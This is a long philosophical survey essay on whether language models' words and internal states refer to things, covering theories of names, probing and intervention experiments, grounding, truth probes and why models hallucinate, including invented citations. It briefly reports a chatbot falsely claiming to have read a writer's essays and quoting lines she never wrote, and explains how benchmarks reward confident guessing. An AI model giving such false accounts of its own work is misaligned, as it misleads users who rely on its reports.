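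The essay proposes that a model's names refer because of what its designers intended. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank sends automatic messages to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, though no employee had either man in mind, because the bank and its customers set up the system to use names that way. A general intention can therefore make a name refer even in a sentence that nobody planned. But the father had once filled in a form at the bank, and the form connects the message to him. Designers who want a model to say true things about Mozart need a similar connection, and the training texts provide it for most of what the model prints about him. The proposal is thus much closer to Koch's than the essay suggests.

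Common names are a problem for theories that use training texts to explain what a model refers to. In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever held that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it got in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to a famous boxer. The name in the model's answer more plausibly comes from the customer's own message or account. A causal theory should therefore base reference on the source of the particular use, which may differ from the source of most uses in the training texts.

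Jessica Pepp (2025) drops the requirement of an intention. According to Millière and Buckner, she draws on cases of involuntary reference and on children's competence with language, and concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass reference on. A groom who accidentally says his former wife's name at the altar does seem to have referred to her. But if repetition is enough, a parrot that has learned to squawk "Napoleon" is also producing a word that refers to the emperor. Pepp could accept this, since a recording of the name refers to him too, and still deny that the parrot is telling anyone anything.

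### Does every use need a mind behind it?

Grindrod argues that many philosophers have been applying the wrong theories to language models by asking whether they meet the conditions for *mental* intentionality. Grindrod thinks that the core of a language model, its training on prediction, probably does not meet them. But *linguistic* intentionality depends on an existing system of words. Even if people needed intentions to establish that "Salzburg" names Salzburg, it does not follow that every later use of the name needs one.

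One theory Grindrod applies is Gareth Evans's, which distinguishes the *producers* of a name's use from its *consumers*. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add to what people say about it. Consumers only take up the name and the information that goes with it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the fullest sense. On Grindrod's view, a model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans also required speakers to show that they intend to take part in one naming practice rather than another, mainly to deal with names that several people share. Grindrod removes this condition and suggests that the conversation that follows might settle which person a name refers to.

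Grindrod also uses Millikan's account of words, on which a word has its meaning because of the function that explains why people keep reproducing it. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand is not reproducing anything. A simple program that selects each word based only on the previous one does reproduce words, but Grindrod thinks that the words' functions do not explain its selections. A language model has learned many of the factors that lead people to use a word. The two programs therefore seem to differ in degree, which is awkward if a printed sentence has to be either meaningful or not.

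Stone and Stojnić think that no new theory is necessary, because the first premise is not true even of people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by a slip of the tongue. Her sentence is false, and would lose her a point in a quiz, although she never intended to use the word "rats". On their account, which word a speaker has used depends on which item in her mental vocabulary produced the sound, and the word's meaning depends on its history. English has two words spelled "racket", one that goes back to Arabic and one that began as an imitation of noise. The name of Kripke's aardvark and the emperor's name are likewise different words with the same spelling. A model acquires its words from people's texts and selects among them as it writes, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that the model's words have their ordinary meanings. They compare the model to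 a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves although it does not intend to follow the rules.

The slip of the tongue is a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since no thought about rats led the speaker to say "rats". They could reply that she usually has intentions about her words, and that a slip is meaningful only because of this. The example does not show that something with no intentions could produce a meaningful sentence. Another of Stone and Stojnić's examples is weaker. A doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a test. The message is meaningful, but the doctor did intend those words, just not for the nurse.

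Stone and Stojnić also have to explain words whose reference changes from one occasion to the next. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz is reacting to the tickling, but to Stanley if the sentence is comparing two things done to him. They argue that rules of language fix what "him" refers to once the connection between the two halves is settled. A speaker's intention could settle that connection, but when a model prints the sentence without any context, it is hard to see what would.

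### Giving the model the intentions

Cappelen and Dever reject the second premise. They take it as plainly observable that when people ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers. Answering, they argue, is a speech act, speech acts are actions, and anything that acts has intentions. Anything that reliably answers questions also knows things, and so has beliefs. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They think the judgements people form in billions of conversations with it count for far more than a few philosophers' reactions to the octopus thought experiment.

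The observation that ChatGPT answers questions is the argument's weak point, because a sceptic can say that it "answers" only in the sense that a pocket calculator does. Hundreds of millions of people find it natural to say more, but that cannot decide between the two sides, because both predict that the sentences will seem meaningful. On the sceptical side, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers automatically give a model's output an *ersatz* meaning by, in effect, pretending that a competent speaker produced it. A reader who has asked about flying mammals takes "bat" to refer to the animal because that reading is relevant and likely to be informative.

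A drawback of ersatz meaning is that if a model's sentences have only this kind of meaning, we cannot strictly call them false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked whether it was really reading them. It replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines that she had not written. Stone and Stojnić want to be able to call this reply false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that it would have been false if a competent speaker had produced it. In practice the two criticisms differ little, but the first is simpler and does not need an imaginary speaker.

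### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question whether meaning needs reference. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though nobody has built one. On a *conceptual role* theory, its content comes from its connections to other concepts, such as energy and friction, and from its role in reasoning. Texts contain much evidence about such connections, so a model might learn them without encountering a machine.

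Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that too many things can share the same pattern of connections. A sentence of the form "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. An electrical component called an AND gate has the same pattern, since its output is on only if both inputs are on, but it does not mean *and*. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block, who developed one such theory, also required connections with perception and behaviour, which language models do not have in any straightforward way.

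Even a successful theory of conceptual role would not show that "Salzburg" refers to Salzburg. If Strawson's distant region of the universe exists, it contains another city whose name has exactly the same connections with the names "Mozart" and "Austria" as they are used there. Conceptual role might give a model's sentences content, but their reference would have to come from something else, most plausibly the history of the words.

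### A name for the left ear

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) hold that a language model is a cultural technology whose output has derived meaning, somewhat as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intended nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the photocopy is meaningful only because the machine preserved what Carson wrote, whereas models rarely just copy. One can answer that a new sentence made of old words may still get its meaning from those words. This answer is not available when a model produces a new name, which has no earlier use to get its meaning from, and Lederman and Mahowald noticed that this is a problem for their view.

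Stone and Stojnić describe two of Lederman and Mahowald's tasks. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to rename a real historical figure and describe that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is recognisably Robespierre, though presumably nobody had called him that before. In the other task, a model had to name parts of a picture it had just drawn. Suppose it types a cat's face out of slashes and brackets and names the left ear "Pim". If "Pim" refers to anything, it refers to a few marks on the screen, which did not exist when people wrote the training texts.

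Lederman and Mahowald respond with *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them is the most tractable way to explain what it does. On this view, the model may well have intended to name the ear. But then it seems that the model should also have intentions when it prints "Salzburg", which would make the comparison with a photocopier unnecessary.

Stone and Stojnić deny that the new names require an intention. They imagine a friend who plays the renaming game with Paul Barras in mind, another figure of the Revolution, but misremembers the facts and describes Robespierre. They hold that her text is about Robespierre anyway. Some people will say that she has described Barras wrongly, just as many speakers describe Gödel wrongly in Kripke's story. But a description can fix the reference of a new name, as it did for "Jack the Ripper". If the model prints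 "Let's call the left ear Pim", "Pim" can get its reference from the drawing on the screen and the words "left" and "ear", which already have their histories. Its reference is then no harder to explain than that of any other word the model prints.

It is harder to determine what the name refers to if the model just prints "Pim" next to the drawing. The name could belong to the ear, the face or the whole picture. If a child had written it, it would normally refer to one of these, and she could tell us which. The model's later sentences might settle what the name refers to, for instance if it then printed "Pim is longer than the other ear", but until then the name may not refer to anything. Pepp suggests that a model might have "basic reference", the ability to have a particular thing in mind, which is more primitive than belief or intention. If the model had the ear in mind when it printed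 "Pim", the name could refer to the ear from the start. Whether the model had the ear in mind depends on what its activations represented at that moment, which nobody can tell from the printed word.

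## What a language model's internal states represent

Before a model prints "Pim" beside its drawing of a cat, it computes a huge number of values called *activations*, which include the vector for each token at each layer. Activations differ from one text to the next, while the numbers set by training stay the same. Researchers can record and change activations far more precisely than anyone can record and change activity in a brain. When a model is about to complete "The capital of Poland is", its activations might represent something about Poland, or something about text, such as how often "Warsaw" follows words like these. Or they might represent nothing and just be steps in a calculation that ends with the right word.

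Engineers often rule out the last possibility by definition, because they use "representation" for almost any activation pattern that correlates with the input. Millière and Buckner note that philosophers usually require more than correlation, and describe two experimental tests for whether a pattern meets this stricter requirement.

### Singular or plural

After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. A model that gets this right may represent the subject as plural.

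The information test uses a *probe*, a simple program that learns to sort activations into classes. Researchers collect sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural and record the model's activations for each one. They train the probe on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. Suppose, unrealistically, that the activations consist of two numbers, and that the first is usually near 4 for plural subjects and near 1 for singular ones. The probe could learn to answer "plural" whenever the first number is above 2.5. If it is usually right about the test sentences, the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

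*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines this information as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty, H, about X. If half the subjects are plural, the uncertainty about a subject's number without the activations is 1 bit. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time for both singular and plural subjects, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so its answers carry about 0.53 bits of information. Information is symmetric, as likeness is. The word "keys" carries information about the probe's answers but is not about the probe, so representing must involve more than carrying information.

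A model may also contain information that it never uses. In the use test, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In this example, they could set the first number to 2.5 for every sentence and leave the second unchanged. If the model then prints "is" as readily as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", it was relying on the first number. If it still chooses verbs as well as before, it was not using that information. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at choosing verbs.

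Even a state that passes both tests may have no standard of correctness. Suppose the model prints "The key to the cabinets are", and the probe finds "plural" in its activations. The state could be described as representing *a plural subject*, which is the natural description and makes it wrong here, or as representing *a plural subject, or a singular one with a distracting plural noun after it*, which makes it correct. The probe and the intervention give the same results on either description, so they can't show which is right. The frog's response to the pellet raised the same problem.

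Success alone does not supply the standard either. Yetman describes a person who reliably gets lost because she reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed. She is still using the information in the map, although it never helps her. Millière and Buckner look to function instead, as teleosemantics does. Training presumably kept the state because it helped to predict verbs by tracking whether the subject was singular or plural. By that standard, researchers can test whether a misrepresentation caused the wrong verb. They shift the activations towards "singular", and if the model now prints "is", the misrepresentation probably caused the error. This is evidence only about whether the state fits a sentence, not about whether it fits any actual keys.

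### A board that nobody showed the model

The best-known evidence that a model can represent more than grammar is a 2023 experiment with the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. Its moves were mostly legal, though there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

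Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the model encoded discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. When they changed the activations so that a disc switched sides, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the states passed both tests.

According to Millière and Buckner, later studies from 2024 suggest that the model works out the board using a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a single consistent method. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to choose one. These findings weaken the claim that the model has a unified picture of the game more than they weaken the claim that its states have content, since people also find their way around towns with a patchwork of rules.

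The Othello experiment is good evidence about the content of the model's internal states, but it provides little evidence about whether that content concerns the world or the text. A correct list of moves determines the position of every disc, so a state that tracks the board always tracks a complicated property of the list as well. There need not even be a board, because a list of legal moves determines a position at each step whether or not anybody played the game. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the states refer to anything.

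### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a list of numbers inside a model could be about something in the world without a person to interpret it. Researchers say that such a state needs "grounding", but they use the word for at least five different connections:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
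|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | entries about dogs in a store of facts |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what the second one is about. This applies to images too. CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions, connects vectors for words to vectors for images, but this doesn't explain how either kind of vector comes to be about dogs, for example. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

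Their account requires, first, that the state carry information about the thing which the model uses and, second, that a process of selection have given the state the function of carrying it. They think the first condition is easy to meet. Most people, like a model, have no direct contact with enriched uranium, but they know about it from people who do. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects that people can alter a model's training texts however they like, so nothing guarantees that the model's states represent the world. But a school could also teach its pupils falsehoods about uranium, and their beliefs would still be about uranium. The lack of a guarantee means that the model's states can be wrong, and a state must be able to be wrong to count as a representation.

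The condition about selection is harder to meet. When a model learns to predict text, training favours whatever token actually came next, whether or not the text is true. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that this could not give a model's states a function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting the next token is only the *proximate* function of these states, and that the states may also have an *ultimate* function, which they perform by predicting.

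A model's internal states most clearly gain the function of carrying information from the later training in which people judge the model's answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 50 per cent and "Canberra" 40 per cent. Judges who care only about accuracy prefer "Canberra", and the training makes that answer more probable relative to "Sydney". Over many such comparisons, it strengthens whatever activations help the model give true answers. Those activations then have the function of carrying information about facts such as capitals, and they misrepresent when they lead to "Sydney". They can keep this function even if the model still makes many mistakes.

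Grindrod found it odd that a procedure as marginal as the later training should determine whether a model has intentionality, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, because quite simple animals have representational states. This is a fair reply, but a related worry is that the later training may leave the model's states about Australia unchanged and alter only which answer it prints. Someone who thinks this training gives models intentionality would have to say that it also selects the states it leaves in place, as natural selection does when it preserves an organ that already works.

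### Can prediction be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone can sometimes give a model's internal states content about the world. Each fact can be stated in many ways. A model could store "Mozart was born in Salzburg", "Salzburg, Mozart's birthplace" and hundreds of other wordings separately, or it could store the connection between Mozart and Salzburg once and use it to predict them all. Storing the connection once uses much less of the model's capacity, so training should favour it.

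A popular mistake also comes in hundreds of wordings, so storing it once saves as much as storing a fact once. The argument explains why one compact state might lie behind many sentences, but not why that state would have the function of matching the world when what people write is wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to limited domains such as Othello, where fixed rules determine which texts are possible. Text and fact rarely diverge in those domains, which makes the argument safer but less interesting.

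Their account implies that researchers cannot show what a model's internal state refers to by examining activations alone. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose adjustable numbers happen to match those of a trained model exactly. Like Swampman, it has no history, so they hold that its states represent nothing. They also imagine a model that was trained only to predict text and reached the same numbers by luck. Its states represent only what prediction can make them represent. All three models would print the same answers and give the same results in every probe and intervention, so researchers also need to know how a model was trained. This is easier to find out for a language model than the equivalent history is for a frog, because developers can keep records of the whole process.

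### Facts or beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also starts from teleosemantics but rejects the conclusion. It argues that after training on prediction, activations represent how often words occur together, and that later training shifts them towards representing what people believe. The people judging the model's answers may be trying to reward true ones, but their opinions determine which answers are rewarded. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the procedure would reward "Sydney".

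This is a serious objection, and it has the same structure as the dispute about whether the frog's cells represent specks or food. The training procedure responds to the judges' opinions, and it is useful because those opinions are usually true. Someone who sides with Neander about the frog should probably say the model's states represent opinions. Someone who sides with Millikan can say they represent facts, because developers keep the procedure for the true answers it leads to.

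The objection is weaker when no judge is involved. If an automatic check runs a program the model has written, the reward depends on whether the program works, regardless of what anyone believes about it. So the states that help a model write working programs are plausibly about what computers do, while the states behind the same model's remarks on art may be about what the judges like.

### A model of appropriate text

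In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant compares language models to maps and scientific models. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even when a tourist tries to use it in Brussels, because norms of use determine what the map is for. Ruyant holds that the norms for language models make them representations of text. If the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet", the output represents an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. The model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts, and its developers decide what is appropriate when they filter the training texts and have people judge the answers. On this view, a user talking to a chatbot is using a tool to imagine how such a conversation would go. If she takes it to be telling her about Venus, she is using it for something it does not represent, as the tourist does with the map.

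Ruyant gives three reasons, none of them strong. The first is that many tokens are only parts of words and don't stand for parts of things. But the letters in "Venus" don't stand for parts of the planet either, and the word still refers to it. The second is that developers train the models on texts, not on measurements of the world. But a historian may know a period only from documents and still have beliefs about the period. The third is that developers call the systems models of language, but a name chosen for a technique need not describe everything the technique now does.

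Ruyant's description of appropriate text also causes difficulties for his view, because it includes factual constraints. If an answer about Venus has to be true to be appropriate, a model may need states that track facts about Venus to produce such an answer. In any case, he is asking what the whole model represents for its users, and its internal states could represent something else. Similarly, a newspaper's weather map represents tomorrow's weather for its readers, while a sensor in the printing press represents the ink level.

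Word vectors better support the view that models represent text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyses Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector by training a small network to predict which words occur near each other. He applies Millikan's idea that a state's content depends on whatever uses the state, and concludes that the vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. He also classes them as what Millikan calls *pushmi-pullyu* representations, which both describe and direct, as the honeybee's dance does. Presumably the vectors direct the network towards some predictions and away from others.

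Mallory's analysis helps explain a well-known result about Word2Vec's vectors. If we subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen". With made-up vectors of two numbers, (5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 4) = (5, 4). The network can make its predictions just by matching patterns in text, such as "king" occurring near "his" and "queen" near "her", so the two numbers need not represent royalty and sex. The analysis doesn't extend automatically to current models, because Word2Vec has no attention and no later training on judged answers. But it does show that teleosemantics can support the view that internal states represent text as easily as the view that they represent the world.

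### Where common text and fact differ

Researchers have found many similarities in structure between a language model's activations and things outside it. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the match was modest. Another study found directions in the activations along which events are ordered by date and places by location.

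Williams warns that these matches may be side effects. People use "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences, so the statistics of colour words already resemble the arrangement of the colours. A model's performance might depend entirely on its match with these statistics. The model would then match the colours too, but that match would not contribute to its performance. To show that a model represents colours, researchers would have to show that it uses its match with the colours.

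We can also apply the use test to a relation. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that a model adds to its activations when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" in answering a question about capitals. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The change had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this cannot be the whole mechanism, but the model does seem to use the relation between the vectors for a country and its capital.

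It could still be a relation between words. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. A model that still prints "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to continue the text as most people would. Real cases exist as well, because the city that people mention most often with a country is not always its capital:

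| Country | City that writers probably mention most with it | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sydney | Canberra |
| Nigeria | Lagos | Abuja |
| Poland, in Williams's story | Warsaw | Kraków |

Williams uses such cases to design an experiment. Researchers would adjust a model's activations so that the relations among them match the real capitals more closely, and separately so that they match the common pairings more closely. The adjustment that improves the model's performance more would show which match it exploits. For a model trained only to predict text, performance means how well it predicts, while for one also trained to give true answers, it means how often its answers are true. The results could differ between the two models. A model trained only on prediction might even exploit the match with the real capitals, if it uses them as a step towards predicting what badly informed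 people would write.

Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them towards the coordinates helped only a little. Williams has two reservations, the first being that these models had learned only to predict text, so by his standard the experiment should have measured how well they predicted text rather than whether their answers were true. The second is that Chen and colleagues tested only whether the activations match geography, and not whether they match patterns of words. This matters more, because the most common answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?" is also the true one, so either match could explain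 the result. The experiment is good evidence that the models use something that matches the map, but not that they represent the map.

### Looking for truth

Other researchers have looked for a state that represents whether a sentence is true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein call it a live hypothesis that models have such a state, because tracking truth is useful for many tasks. As Millière and Buckner summarise their proposal, the state would have to be accurate, consistent with other such states, readable by the same method across different subjects, and used by the model.

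Early probes for truth did not meet this standard. In a separate 2024 study, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements and then tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes did worse than chance. A probe that had detected nothing would be right about half the time, so these had detected something other than truth. For example, a probe that responded to a familiar pairing of city and country would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" true. The failure concerns content, because the probes had found a feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones. The models may still have had a better representation of truth that other probes could find.

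More recent work is more detailed but has not settled the matter. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from different theories: their states carry information, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selective process. Their case for the first two is strong. But showing that training is a selective process is not enough to meet the last condition, because the dispute is about what training selects for. Millière and Buckner also describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of how models handle syllogisms. The models seem to have a general mechanism for drawing the logical conclusion, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable. This suggests that a single reading of "true" or "false" might miss a conflict between two parts of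 one model.

Probes can find only what someone has thought to look for. Newer tools can find features that no one expected by having one language model translate another's activations into sentences. However, the translating model may add information that the activations don't carry. If they carry information only about Mozart, it may still output "Salzburg" because its own training connects the two. Researchers can guard against this by changing the activations and checking that the translation and the first model's behaviour change together. Even then, a good translation is evidence about the activations' content but not about their reference, because its English words refer to things for the people who read it, whether or not the activations do.

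Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that this way of separating the two leaves too much out of reference. He holds that referring to Paris consists in having a profile of abilities, such as distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and picking up the topic again later. He argues that training turns the traces of such abilities in human writing into stable patterns of numbers, which gives models a derivative kind of reference. These profiles plausibly explain what makes a model's states useful, but, like conceptual roles, they would fit the Paris in Strawson's duplicate region equally well. Reference also depends on the history of the words, as Rhee's emphasis on human practice implies.

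The cat's left ear is an easier case than Paris because the ear is just a few characters in the text the model is processing, so its activations don't have to represent anything outside that text. There is also some evidence about how models track which thing has which feature. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that, in some tasks, a model adds matching tags to the vectors for a thing and its attribute. In "a red cup beside a blue plate", "red" would share a tag with "cup", and "blue" with "plate". The adverbialist could not explain this kind of pairing in the case of Ann and Ben. If "Pim" shared a tag with the characters that make up the left ear, and moving that tag to the right ear made the model describe Pim as the right ear, that would be good evidence that "Pim" had named the left ear from the start.

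## Whether a language model's statements can be corrected by the facts

Suppose that "Mozart" in a language model's output refers to Mozart, and that the model's activations represent him. If the model prints "Mozart was born in Vienna", the sentence is about Mozart and is false. A person who said this might look it up or hear a friend object, and then take it back, but the model may keep printing it.

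Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that we cannot tell from a theory of content or reference whether an error of this kind can be corrected. He calls a statement *answerable* to the extent that a discrepancy with the facts can affect whether it is made, kept or withdrawn. He assesses answerability for an *arrangement*, which is the model together with whatever records, tools, sensors and reviewers are in use for the task. The arrangement includes only things that can still affect the statement, so a laboratory whose results cannot affect a chatbot's statement does not make that statement more answerable.

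### One sentence about lead

Reynolds's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". In a laboratory, it may come from a calibrated assay, a chemical measurement that technicians check against known standards. If the sample had contained 5 mg, the reading would have been different, and if the instrument had drifted, the checks could have shown it. A model with no connection to the laboratory can print the same sentence because such reports usually contain numbers like this, and it would have done so even if the sample had contained 5 mg. Both statements have the same content, and both are true if the sample does contain 3.2 mg of lead, but the model's is true by luck, much as the experience of Lewis's blind man matched the landscape by luck.

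The model's statements still depend partly on the facts. Many of its training texts come from people who measured things and corrected their mistakes. If the effects of those corrections survive in the model's output, its statements have what Reynolds calls *derivative answerability*. This is presumably why models are usually right about Mozart's birthplace. The texts' influence on the model is not enough, since propaganda can shape a model too, and propagandists revise their work to suit an audience rather than to match the facts.

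*Live answerability* requires that a new discrepancy can still affect what the arrangement produces. *Corrective control* is stronger, because the arrangement must be able to detect the new error and repair it. Reynolds gives five conditions:

1. Information about the thing in question reaches the arrangement.
2. The arrangement can register a mismatch.
3. The check does not just repeat the original error.
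4. The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. The arrangement can respond in time, and in a way that improves the statement.

A thermometer whose monitor gives correct alerts that everyone ignores meets the first four conditions but not the fifth.

Corrective control can also be temporary. If a user points out that Mozart was born in Salzburg, not Vienna, and the chatbot changes its answer, the correction may last only for that conversation unless the system stores it and loads it later. A training procedure that checks a model's arithmetic has corrective control while it runs. The finished model may be good at arithmetic, but that does not enable it to check whether a figure someone typed in this morning is right.

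### Why training rewards guessing

A model with no access to the facts could still print "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models so often print a guess instead. In May 2025 they asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

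Language models make false statements partly because of the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate text. Sentences about birthdays nearly always name a date, so a model learns to name one. If it has no information about a person's birthday, and every date is about equally likely, its guess will be wrong about 364 times in 365. This would happen even if every sentence in the training texts were true.

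Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general result by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen plausible falsehoods. We sort them with the model's own probabilities, counting a statement as true if its probability is above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model writes falsehoods is then at least

The quantity is twice the rate of sorting mistakes, minus the ratio of true statements to false ones, minus a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies.

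For birthdays, the second term is small, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The third is usually small after the first stage of training. So if the model sorts 10 per cent of the statements wrongly, it will write falsehoods nearly 20 per cent of the time, or more often. For facts that follow no pattern, we can also estimate the rate from how many appear only once in the training texts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in those texts appear exactly once, we should expect the model to invent at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many do not appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

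The result does not make invention unavoidable, because a model that always printed "I don't know" would never invent anything. Later training could teach a model to print this only when it lacks the answer. Such training could draw on the model's confidence, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions.

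However, the usual tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 30 per cent confident can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Human judges can have the same effect because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

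Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions should specify a confidence threshold, *t*, above which a model should answer, and that the penalty for errors should depend on it. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points when the threshold is 90 per cent. Guessing at 30 per cent confidence then yields 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average, while answering at 95 per cent confidence yields 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. Such a test still rewards true answers but no longer rewards guessing when confidence is below the threshold.

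### Counting invented references

References in scientific papers are a good place to measure how often language models invent things, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases of publications. Some references were untraceable even before language models became common, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 per cent of references in a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central, and 1.91 per cent in a collection of social science preprints (papers posted before journal review). Across four collections, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

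Other studies find a rise too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with an invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports an audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues, in which the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

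The increase in invented references is much better established than their frequency, on which the studies disagree. The PubMed Central articles have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27 per cent means roughly one invented reference for every seven articles. That is dozens of times the rate Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. Much of the difference may come from method, since a count of fabricated references will miss some, while an excess of untraceable titles may include other kinds of error. Such effects can be large. Another audit first reported that 17 per cent of the references in a set of survey papers were invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrected the figure to about 0.14 per cent after a check of the papers' source files.

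These figures also depend on people, because authors, editors and reviewers could all have removed an invented reference before publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of the invented references submitted to one large preprint server got past its moderators. When they followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there. People could have caught most of them with a quick search.

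An invented reference has no object, and a real source may not support the claim that cites it. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a method by Li and colleagues that checks separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. An audit that checks only for existence will miss unsupported claims that cite real sources.

Some of the details fit Reynolds's picture of a model following a genre. He predicts that models will preserve general patterns better than exact names, quotations and identifiers. *MuninAI* cites a study of 931 papers by Rao and Callison-Burch in which the DOI, a publication's identifying code, was consistently the least accurate part of a reference. This is only weak support, because a single wrong character makes a DOI wrong, so we would expect this under any theory. Zhao and colleagues found that when the named author of an invented work matched a real researcher,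 that researcher had 68.8 per cent more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. This is stronger support, because a famous name makes a reference look plausible whether or not the work exists.

### Which aid should help with which task

If invention comes from a missing connection to the facts, an aid should help only where it supplies the connection that a task needs. Reynolds makes several predictions of this kind:

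| Aid | What it adds | Should help most with | Should help little with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency (sampling several answers and favouring the one they agree on) | agreement among the model's answers | slips in reasoning | facts the model never learned |
| Retrieval (looking up documents) | records | recent events, exact references | things nobody has recorded |
| Running code | results of a calculation or test | sums and programs | facts the code does not use |
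| Images | something to perceive | recognising objects | precise measurement |
| People's ratings | the raters' opinions | conversational style | facts the raters cannot check |

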